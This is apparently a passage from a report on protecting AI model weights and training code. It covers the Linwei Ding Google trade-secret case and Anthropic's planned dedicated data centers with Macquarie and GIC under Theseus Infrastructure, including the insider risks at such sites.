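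A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and wasn't enough to prove that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

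Even so, Ding copied files for nearly a year and kept his job at Google for months afterwards. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up only a few megabytes, far too little for limits on outgoing traffic to catch. The case is therefore better evidence about the danger to training code and methods than to weights.

Legal enforcement was also slow. Police arrested Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the first uploads. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, including his company. By then he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An AI model stolen in 2022 would have been obsolete long before his arrest.

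Ding stole from his employer, Google, which had good reason to help prosecutors. If a host's executives had ordered the theft, the host would have been the defendant and would have held most of the evidence.

### Landlords that don't build models

An AI company can keep its weights off a competitor's computers by renting from a company that builds no models. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to develop data centers in the United States for Anthropic alone. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the new business, Theseus Infrastructure, which will build and operate the sites and lease them to Anthropic on long contracts.

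A landlord like this has no model of its own to improve, and it would lose its main customer if it stole the weights. It could sell them to someone else, but then it would have to trust the buyer to keep quiet. Anthropic will also be the only tenant, so the sites should need no shared computing halls or networks. The partners plan to tailor each site to Anthropic's computing needs, so Anthropic can ask for its own entrances, cameras and secure rooms before construction starts. A tenant moving into a finished cloud data center rarely gets that chance.

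Theseus will still need technicians, guards and contractors, and a competitor or foreign government could bribe one of them. A new operator may also have less experience than Google or Amazon in catching dishonest staff. Through GIC, a government will partly own the landlord, so Anthropic would want to limit what the owners can see. There is no sign, however, that GIC wants access to the weights.

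If Anthropic filled these sites with TPUs, it would also still depend on Google's hardware and firmware.

Theseus won't replace the rival hosts soon. Dina notes that the partners have not announced any locations, sizes or dates.
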